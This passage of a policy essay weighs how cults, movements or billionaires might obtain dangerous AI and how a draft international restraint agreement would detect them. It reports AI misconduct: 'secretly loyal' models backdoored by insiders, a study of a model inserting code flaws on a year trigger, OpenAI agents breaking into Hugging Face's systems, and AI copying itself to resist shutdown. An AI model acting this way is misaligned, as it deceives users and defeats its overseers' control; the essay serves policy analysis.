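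Modifying an open-weight model is the route that best suits a cult or a movement, because it is cheap, currently legal and easy to do in private. Many people have done this, including the volunteers at Nous Research, but there is no well-documented case of anyone turning such a model into a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

### Has society already survived these models?

Because anyone can already download an open-weight model, one more owner may seem to add no danger. If the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, that danger has existed since its release, and defenders have had the model for just as long. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system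 that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because criminals can change their tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Delangue's point is stronger for a model as its maker released it than for what other people may turn it into. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. Between the two releases, people could use V3 but had not yet seen the reasoning system that could be made from it with $294,000 of computing. Better software around a model can have a similar effect without changing the weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

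Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how dangerous modification could make the model by training a private copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The modified model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's private models, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. This is good evidence that a skilled team can't make every open-weight model catastrophic. But the test covered only one model from 2025, and OpenAI had an interest in finding that the model was safe to release.

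AI research is the most worrying use of a modified model. An open-weight model that could reliably find better training methods would help its owner build something society had not yet faced, even if the model had been public for a year. No open-weight model has been publicly shown to do this. Until one is, Delangue's side has the stronger argument about the models already released, but governments can't safely assume that this will hold for the next ones.

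### Stealing the weights

The think tank RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts possible thieves into five classes and defines a security level (SL) meant to stop each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes for the theft of research ideas.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
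|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

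A cult like Aum would probably belong in the third class. A billionaire could match the budget in the bottom row, but not the other advantages RAND assumes those attackers have, including legal protection from a government and secret access that spies have built up over decades. A company that really met SL3 should therefore be able to stop most cults, and one that really met SL4 should stop most billionaires. RAND's specialists agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

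It is difficult to tell which level each company has reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the measures required at the lower levels, and that SL3 is probably achievable without fundamentally changing a company. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop most criminal groups but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research, but these recommendations don't show whether the company has reached those levels.

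No company can credibly claim SL5. RAND called it impossible in 2024, and the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared only in May 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said some model weights were still on researchers' laptops, though companies would probably end this. Attackers may also improve faster than defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous, so a cult might one day carry out attacks that now require an intelligence agency.

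RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both companies had already given out copies of the models that leaked. There is no well-documented public case of outsiders breaking into a laboratory and taking a frontier model.

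One reason may be that theft gains so little now. A thief would risk prison to be only a few months ahead of someone who waited for the next open-weight release. If governments banned both new open-weight releases and the training of better models, the strongest private model would keep its lead for years, making it more worth stealing. Laboratories would have to guard it throughout, perhaps with less money and fewer staff. If they chose to destroy it instead, it would be hard to prove that they had deleted every copy, since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

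Methods for building AI are easier to steal than a model's weights. A terabyte of data is awkward to remove unnoticed, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a researcher can give away a valuable method in a short conversation. A cult would gain more from weights, which it could run on a few machines. A billionaire with thousands of chips might prefer the methods, because he could use them to train a stronger model of his own.

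### Help from inside a laboratory

An employee with access may not need to break in. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He allegedly did this over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Ding was accused of taking designs, not model weights, but the case suggests how long an insider can go unnoticed. The FBI also blamed an insider, a scientist at an army laboratory, for the anthrax letters of 2001.

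The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people can copy the model's weights. Suppose one employee in a thousand would secretly help a movement. If 1,000 employees could copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 63%. If only 30 could, the chance is about 3%. Some of RAND's specialists wanted companies to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

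A faction inside a laboratory could also alter a model's behavior without stealing its weights. Davidson and colleagues call a model "secretly loyal" if it appears to serve its users and follow the law while advancing the interests of one person or small group. In their main example, a chief executive has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and he tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until a government or an army deploys a descendant that can help him seize power.

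Researchers have demonstrated part of this. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the team had planted it deliberately and knew what to look for. It would be much harder to create a loyalty that could last through several generations of models and lead them to act at a good moment.

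Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons design, and they make no claim about how many people would attempt a coup. They see laboratory leaders as the main danger because ordinary employees would have to alter the training without their colleagues noticing. A movement might get a few members hired, but it would need the right people on the right teams. Independent audits and security rules that also bind senior executives would make this harder.

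The closest public case was a crude one in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours, partly because the change was to a short written prompt and had obvious effects. A change to the model's weights that stayed dormant most of the time would be much harder to find.

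Using insiders suits a movement that already has believers in the industry, and it requires almost no money. A restraint agreement would weaken the version in which an insider gives a model a secret loyalty, because laboratories would stop training the successors meant to inherit it. The agreement would be less effective against a member who had copied a model's weights before it took effect.

### Buying the company

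A billionaire may be able to get models, chips and staff all at once. In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors, including xAI and Valor Equity Partners, offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk said he wanted to return the company to its open and safety-focused origins. His lawyers told a court he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its plan to become a more conventional business. Four days after the offer became public, the board unanimously rejected it and said OpenAI was not for sale.

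Musk had succeeded in buying Twitter in 2022. Its board first tried to block him, but shareholders stood to make money from his $44 billion offer, and the board accepted it within two weeks. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders he could appeal to. Its directors had a legal duty to its charitable mission, and state attorneys general could intervene in any sale of its assets. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the business and the power to appoint the company's board.

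Even someone who succeeds in buying an AI company may not keep the staff it needs to operate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An owner who ordered the staff to break the law would presumably lose many of them. The owner would still have the model weights, which are enough for running or modifying an existing model.

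Smaller companies are more affordable. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license the models of the start-up Inflection, and hired most of its staff. Many billionaires could pay that much. But a buyer gains little from a company that publishes its weights unless he wants its staff, chips or unreleased models. Musk already had xAI when he bid for OpenAI, and so far it has been easier for a billionaire to gain control of a laboratory by starting one than by buying a leader in the field.

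No cult or movement is known to have bought a frontier laboratory, and few could afford to try. A billionaire would have to buy one before a ban, when the sale could still look like ordinary business. After a ban, inspectors would have a reason to look more closely at any laboratory that changed owners. The billionaire's best chance of keeping anything hidden would be to copy the weights before the inspectors arrived.

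## Would an agreement restraining AI detect and stop them?

No agreement restraining AI is in force, so nobody can observe how well one works. The most detailed proposal, a draft by Scher and colleagues, is designed mainly to let the United States and China check on each other, but it would also require every member state to enforce the rules on people within its own borders. For a billionaire or a cult, the agreement would therefore work like an ordinary criminal law, enforced by police and customs officers.

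### What the draft would forbid

The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports it in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

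The limit for older models is stricter because training them already took so much computing. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from running those models, so they aim to prevent large modifications. A technical body set up under the agreement could tighten the limits at short notice and make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

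Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Smaller groups of chips would count together if their owners linked them. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would exceed the limit by accident. An earlier version, which Scher (2025) presented in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the limit at eight. Scher and colleagues settled on 16 partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find, but they think governments might have to lower the limit to eight.

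New chips would be easier to control than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members could sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone outside the agreement.

### Five years on sixteen chips

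At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (16 × 989 trillion × 0.4), so they would need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a shorter number format that doubles the chip's rated speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

A group that trained a model for the full five years would use less than a third of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, and it could have downloaded a better model on the first day. It would break the law after 18 days, when its training passed 10²² FLOP. But owning 16 chips would be legal, and no inspector would be there to see how the group used them.

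The protection weakens if methods keep improving. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve when the agreement began, if the builder started later and used the newest methods:

| Improvement in methods per year | Start after 1 year | Start after 2 years | Start after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.5× | 40 months | 27 months | 18 months |
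| 3× | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 18 days | 2 days |

Governments could respond by lowering the limit on chips. But at 3× a year, they would have to cut it from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

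Sixteen chips are more useful for modifying an existing model than for training a new one. In just over a year, they could do the 147,000 chip-hours of work that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. This would take between 1 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on utilisation, which would probably break the limit for older models, but again no inspector would be monitoring the chips. They could also run most open-weight models, although 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3 comfortably.

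How well an agreement works against a small group depends a lot on what is already public when it begins. A cult with 16 chips can do little unless somebody has already released a model that is dangerous or could easily be made so, in which case the chip limit comes too late.

### The ban on research

To keep methods from improving, the draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also prohibit work on better AI chips and on training across separate sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

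Monitoring chips alone would do little to help inspectors enforce limits on algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 methods used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out how much computing the experiments in each original paper used. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, and so would a limit on total computing equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. That total is roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in under two days.

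The Transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used one machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed, and a single H100 could now repeat all their reported experiments in a little over a day. According to Ho and colleagues, it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could undermine the agreement with almost no warning.

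These figures understate the computing that research takes. Barnett counted published experiments, not the failures before them or the larger tests after them. He also left out post-training and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to use fewer, so some of the 36 methods might have worked with less computing than they used. Among the methods that took measurable amounts of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, half of such work in 2028 would need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap on computing would slow research more than it would have in the past.

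Scher guesses that the ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, the improvement now made in one year would take ten years at 10% and a century at 1%. Progress might fall less than effort, because those who carried on might include some of the most able researchers, and AI systems might do some of their work. The estimate also depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban. In his 2025 talk, Scher named verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

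A second check might catch someone who makes a discovery on a small hidden cluster and then wants to use it at scale. Inspectors would monitor all large clusters and compare the code of any sizeable training run with the list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would reveal forbidden research, so the builder would have to do without those clusters or risk exposure.

### Which builders would the authorities notice?

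Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for finding existing chips, in which governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest of those above the limit within two years. These are targets, and nobody has attempted such a search. A billionaire who wanted to train a large model would need a cluster that the authorities hoped to find within weeks or months, while a cult might need only a cluster within the limit, which they would not be looking for.

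The ratings below are likewise judgements, based on how each kind of builder would have to work:

| Method | Billionaire | Movement | Cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Strong | Weak if members each own a few | Fair if it buys many at once |
| Power use | Strong only for the largest sites | Very weak | Very weak |
| Financial intelligence | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Interviews with researchers | Strong | Strong | Weak if it trains its own members |
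| Whistleblower rewards | Strong | Fair | Weak until somebody loses faith |
| Stings | Fair | Strong while it recruits | Fair |

Manufacturers and server companies know who bought their chips in the last few years, and governments could compare these sales records with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues consider this very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or fewer. This comparison is the main obstacle for a billionaire who buys chips before a ban and hopes to keep them.

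An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Satellites can usually spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 chips. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a workshop or a large farm. A cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would draw only 1.4 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommended tracking the chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres.

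**Financial intelligence.** Scher suggests looking for payments that indicate someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. Banks already have to examine large transfers, so a billionaire who moved tens of millions of dollars into an unknown company would probably prompt questions. But a cult's purchases could look like those of any small business, as Aum's did.

**Interviews.** Officials would question people who used to do restricted research and keep track of where they work. This seems possible, since there would be perhaps tens of thousands of people to follow, and an expert's sudden disappearance would be a useful clue. The method should work well against anyone who recruits from AI companies, but it would miss a cult member who learned the skills at home. Scher also mentions lie detectors, but only as a reason to investigate further, since scientists have not shown that they can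 reliably screen people.

**Whistleblower rewards.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects using their information, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme would suit cases against billionaires, because a $1 billion penalty would bring the informant at least $100 million. If a cult lost only $500,000 worth of chips, the reward would be $50,000 to $150,000, so a government would do better to promise a fixed sum in such cases. The draft would also cancel secrecy clauses in employment contracts and offer asylum to informants and their families.

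Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of informing in any year, a figure invented for illustration. A billionaire's team of 150 would almost certainly not last a year without a report (0.95^150 is under 0.1%), while a group of five would have a 60% chance of lasting two years. The 5% figure must be too high for some cults. About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle knew about its weapons for around five years, and no senior member told the police. At 5% a year, the chance that none of them would inform was below 5%.

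Police could run stings by posing as dealers with unregistered chips or as engineers looking for illegal work. Scher and colleagues rate this as very useful for finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, where satellites and electricity bills don't help. Undercover officers would have had several chances to catch Aum, which bought equipment through front companies and tried to hire a Russian chemical engineer. A movement is even more vulnerable, because it has to approach strangers and some of its members may publish their results or hold meetings out of conviction.

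Interviews, whistleblowers and stings depend on the project needing people. Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, only chips will be necessary. A billionaire with a few loyal engineers and a capable model would then be nearly as hard to expose as a cult, unless inspectors found his chips.

The authorities must also act on what they learn. Japan's police had good reasons to search Aum's buildings long before they did, but making poison gas was not in itself a crime. Under the draft, unapproved training would be illegal, so police could get a warrant before anyone was harmed. Researchers also tend to keep notes, code and records of experiments, which would help prosecutors. If the site were in another member country, the United States and China could jointly demand an inspection, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours.

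### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Governments can only follow chips whose records they trust. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export rules. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden, but criminal cases confirm that the trade is large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s. At about $31,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers, many of them allegedly bound for China.

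If one in a thousand of the smuggled chips ended up with a private builder, he would have between 100 and 1,000. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months, and 1,000 could do it in a month. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that the risk depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the world's total. An inspectorate could therefore account for 99% of the world's chips and still fail.

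Past smuggling may overstate what a private builder could get, though. The smugglers supplied companies in China, whose government wanted the chips. Under the draft, China would help look for them. A dealer who now risks prosecution in America would also risk it in China, for supplying a customer whom both governments thought might kill everyone.

Distributed training means training one model across many separate sites. Chips in a normal cluster constantly exchange results over very fast cables, so separating them by long distances slows training. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send less data. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that it had trained across three continents on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained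 over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training used nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, an eightfold increase in 16 months and about half of the draft's limit for new models. DeepSeek-V3's training still used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B's.

Both projects worked in public with willing participants. A secret version would need trustworthy people at every site, so it would suit a movement with members in many countries better than a cult that lives in one place. The police would also have more sites to find. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet companies to look for telltale traffic. Barnett notes that lowering the limit would make the inspections more intrusive, and that competent builders might disguise the traffic.

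Foreign officers cannot search a house in an uncooperative state without that state's permission. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly every country would join an agreement led by the United States and China, partly because members could keep buying chips. Barnett thinks governments could manage a few holdouts through diplomacy, sanctions or the threat of force. The draft permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, and requires whoever carries one out to explain publicly what it targeted and when it will stop. A holdout would hardly risk such an attack to protect a cult, though it might to protect its own military programme. A member state could also refuse to open a secret base. Most of the methods above would not reach a private builder sheltered by such a state.

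Chips already in hiding would eventually wear out, but Barnett judges it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress, since nobody can take back a published method. That makes the research ban more important than finding the last hidden cluster, although the ban is also harder to enforce.

### Denying AI to rogue actors

Some people who oppose or doubt a general ban still want to keep AI from cults and terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They would not rely on threats against terrorists and other rogue actors, whom they consider less predictable than states. They want governments to limit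 what such people are able to do instead.

They propose three kinds of protection:

- **Compute security**: governments know where advanced chips are and stop smugglers from moving them.
- **Information security**: companies protect model weights and research secrets from theft.
- **AI security**: companies build models that refuse to help with attacks and watch for customers who try to misuse them.

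Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and buyers would have to report every resale or move. Officers would visit to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether any had been removed. Software in each chip would check its location by timing signals from known points, and would disable the chip unless the supplier regularly renewed its permission.

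Checking chips' locations would help less against private builders than against smuggling between countries. The checks are accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, so they could show that a chip had reached China but not that it had moved from a university to a cult's farmhouse nearby. Requiring chips to get regular permission to run would be more useful, since a supplier could cut off a stolen chip wherever it was. But most existing chips lack such controls, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline an update that added them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

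They also claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is true of the largest, but a group that has bought or stolen a finished model needs only a few dozen chips to run it. Their plan lets the leading companies keep improving their models, so those companies would also have to keep increasingly dangerous weights from leaking. Laboratory security and the decision to publish weights would then matter more against a cult than chip controls. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this more directly by trying to prevent anyone from training such a model.

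### How much watching would it take?

Nick Bostrom argues that if technology ever let ordinary people destroy cities, governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, which conventional policing could not do. He imagines the most extreme form of detection, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send help or police. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's income.

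Bostrom presents this as a way to see what safety might require in such a world, not as a policy to adopt now. He recognises that a tyrant could use the system to make his rule permanent, even if it were built only for emergencies. But he thinks it might be worth developing some of the capacity early, since a dangerous discovery could leave no time to build it. The argument is weak for AI as long as building a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work.

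Even the milder measures in the draft would affect people who have done nothing wrong. Officials would follow the careers of thousands of researchers, some of whom would face questions from foreign governments about their work. The ban on teaching and publishing certain methods would restrict speech. US law already treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works outside the government. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* in 1979 before the Supreme Court could decide.

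Governments also have a long history of using security powers against their critics. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms while supposedly investigating communist influence, then used the recordings to try to discredit him. An agency with the power to search laboratories and read researchers' files could do the same to a journalist or a political opponent. Scher, who supports restrictions, warns of political repression, surveillance overreach and the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower schemes fairly safe in this respect, but thinks some of the other 27 measures on his list would need extremely careful design.

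Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports, and that narrow powers, shared control and openness would limit abuse. They also think having no agreement would be worse for freedom, because superintelligence that stayed under control might give between one and ten people more power than any government has had. Supporters of an agreement add that software could do much of the checking and show an inspector only the suspicious cases. These replies are reasonable, but the argument about concentrated power will persuade only people who think superintelligence is coming. Shared control by the United States and China would not reassure everyone either.

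A stronger reply is that controlling chips early would intrude less on people than waiting would. While training dangerous AI still takes thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of data centres and tens of thousands of experts, and most people would never meet an inspector. Once there is a dangerous model that runs on a few chips, governments would have to find every small cluster and check what its owner was doing with it. If methods improved until a single consumer chip could train such a model, governments would have to monitor hundreds of millions of homes or abandon the controls.

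This argument only works if governments act before the dangerous model exists and the research ban then holds. If the ban failed, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and inspections that people had accepted because they were limited to data centres would gradually spread to their homes. Someone who thinks the danger is remote also has a fair reason to wait, because most powers that governments take for an emergency outlast it. But if that person turns out to be wrong, the controls would have to be much harsher and would be less likely to work.

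## Does Aum's failure predict failure in AI?

Aum spent years on biological weapons and produced none that worked, but its chemist made sarin within weeks. A rich cult would probably waste its money trying to build dangerous AI if the work is like growing anthrax, but a cult with one good engineer might succeed on a small scale if it is more like making nerve agents.

### Comparing the work

The last column describes an attempt to train a large model from scratch.

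| | Aum's germs | Aum's nerve agents | A large AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Many, but they left out much of the handwork | Enough for a chemist to make small batches | Good on basic methods, poor on data and the leading companies' newest methods |
| Goods on open sale | Equipment; the cult avoided buying microbes because the seller might remember | Nearly everything, through the cult's companies | Chips, until a ban |
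| Feedback | Confusing tests on mice | A chemical check within about an hour | Error measurements throughout the run |
| Practised skill | Essential, and nobody had it | One chemist had it for the laboratory, nobody for the factory | Essential for large runs |
| Scale | 450 tonnes of botulinum broth, apparently all harmless | A few litres could kill; the factory meant to make tonnes never worked | Thousands of chips for weeks or months |
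| Visibility | A foul smell | Leaks and chemical traces | Chip sales, and electricity use at the largest sites |
| Copying | A dangerous culture could have grown without limit, but Aum never had one | Each attack used up its batch | Anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing |

Visible signs only help if somebody follows them up. When Aum's neighbours complained about the smell in 1993, police collected samples of the liquid, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

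### What would carry over

Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, traces many of Aum's problems to how it chose and used its people. Aum insisted on devotion and secrecy, and it left relatively unskilled members to run and maintain the equipment, which contributed to accidents and leaks. The people who made the agents also had to build the sprayers and carry out the attacks, though they had no experience of planning an operation.

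These problems have little to do with chemistry. A cult with 20 trusted members and 2,000 chips would need those 20 people to prepare data, repair machines, write code and guard the building, and they would probably do some of these jobs badly.

Zanders also offers a reason why a finished weapon can differ so much from the one its makers wanted. He treats a weapons programme as a series of obstacles. Getting past each one takes money, time or internal argument, and the compromises add up. Leaders with only a vague idea of what the weapon is for are more likely to choose a poor agent or a poor way of spreading it. Asahara wanted to bring on Armageddon, but his followers ended up piercing plastic bags of sarin with umbrellas. A leader who asked for a machine god would give his engineers just as little guidance about which data to collect and which abilities to train.

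Flattery would also be a problem in an AI project. Global Security Newswire reports that Aum's senior members often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. An AI engineer could easily exaggerate progress by training the model on the questions in a well-known test, and a leader who couldn't read code might order a larger training run because of the score.

All of this harms a long project with many people more than a short one with few. It is therefore a good reason to expect a cult to fail at a two-year attempt to train a frontier model, but a weaker reason to expect one engineer to fail at modifying a downloaded model in two weeks.

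### What would not

Aum's biologists could not tell what they were growing. Bleek thinks they may have collected soil and cultured it without separating the botulinum bacterium from the thousands of other species in it. One member recalled that some of the broth contained a bacterium Japanese cooks use to ferment soybeans.

AI engineers can see much more. The training software repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so a damaged data file or a wrong setting will often show up within hours. This matters a great deal in a project with several steps. Suppose there are four, and each attempt at a step has a 30% chance of working:

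- A group that sees only the final result has to get all four right together. Its chance is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and five complete attempts raise that to only 4%.
- A group that can check each step, and try it up to five times before moving on, has a chance of (1 − 0.7⁵)⁴, or 48%.

These figures are invented, but they show how two equally clumsy groups could get very different results. Aum's germ programme was close to the first case. An AI project would be closer to the second, but wouldn't fully match it. A model that sees the same passage many times will memorise it, so its measured error can fall without any gain in ability. Low error also doesn't show whether a model can carry out a long task, so the builders would need other tests for that.

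Failure would also set an AI project back less than it did Aum. A failed training run doesn't poison anyone or draw complaints from neighbours. It wastes computing time, but the group keeps its chips and any saved copies of the model. If the leader loses patience halfway through, the engineers still have a weaker model, whereas Aum's half-working factory never produced any sarin.

Advice is also easier to get than it was in 1990. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) mentions a theory that Endo did not understand the difference between the botulinum bacterium and the poison it makes. A chatbot could have explained this and raised problems he didn't know to ask about. Still, knowing the difference would not have given him a dangerous strain or practice in growing one. This gap between advice and practice is smaller in AI engineering, because most of the work is writing and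 running code, and an AI agent can do some of that itself.

The biggest difference is that an AI model can be copied. Aum's chemist had to make a new batch of sarin for every attack, but someone who trains a dangerous model has to succeed only once, and then anyone who gets the file has the model too. Many failed projects would be little comfort if even one succeeded and put its model online.

Copying also makes a police search less of a threat. Fear of a search was one of the main things that held Aum back, because it led the group to destroy material it could not quickly replace. An AI builder who expected a search could copy the model to a portable drive and hide it, or upload it. Uploading a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. He would still lose his chips, which are much harder to hide, and without them he could not train a successor.

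### Germs or nerve agents?

In most rows of the table, AI looks more like Aum's chemistry than its biology. The instructions are fairly good, builders can buy the equipment while it is legal, and they soon find out whether something has worked. But Aum had two chemistry projects with opposite results, and each corresponds to a different way of getting dangerous AI.

Modifying an open-weight model resembles Tsuchiya's laboratory work, in that one trained person can follow published methods with modest equipment and quickly learn whether they worked. Pre-training a large model is more like Aum's work on the sarin factory, because the basic process is public but full-scale runs bring new faults that take experience to fix. Aum did not get past that stage, despite its enthusiasm and $30 million. A group that also needed new training methods would face something more like Endo's problem, because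 a promising result in a small experiment may not hold at full scale.

The comparison with Tsuchiya fails in one important respect. He could turn ordinary chemicals into sarin, a poison that killed people in gram quantities, but an engineer with a few chips has to start with a model that somebody else has released. If that model is far from dangerous, he can't turn it into anything comparable to sarin, however skilled he is. If it is already close to dangerous, he may need less skill than Tsuchiya had.

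How the group plans to use the model also matters. A cult that used AI to design a germ would still have to grow it and spread it without infecting its own members. AI might give the cult better advice at each stage, but people would have to do the physical work. A model that attacked computer networks would not require that work.

### Incompetent builders

A bungled weapon usually does nothing, like Aum's germs, or injures the people who made it. A bungled AI project would most likely waste money on a weak model, but it could also produce a capable model that its builders can't control. Making a model capable and keeping it under control are partly separate tasks, and capability is much easier to measure. Engineers can tell from falling error that a model is learning, but not how it will behave when nobody is checking. OpenAI has far more experts than any cult could recruit, and its agents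 still broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Barnett describes how such an accident could become uncontrollable. Future systems may be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. Some systems with these abilities might spread widely and do little harm, but a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might not work, since some data centres have shielding.

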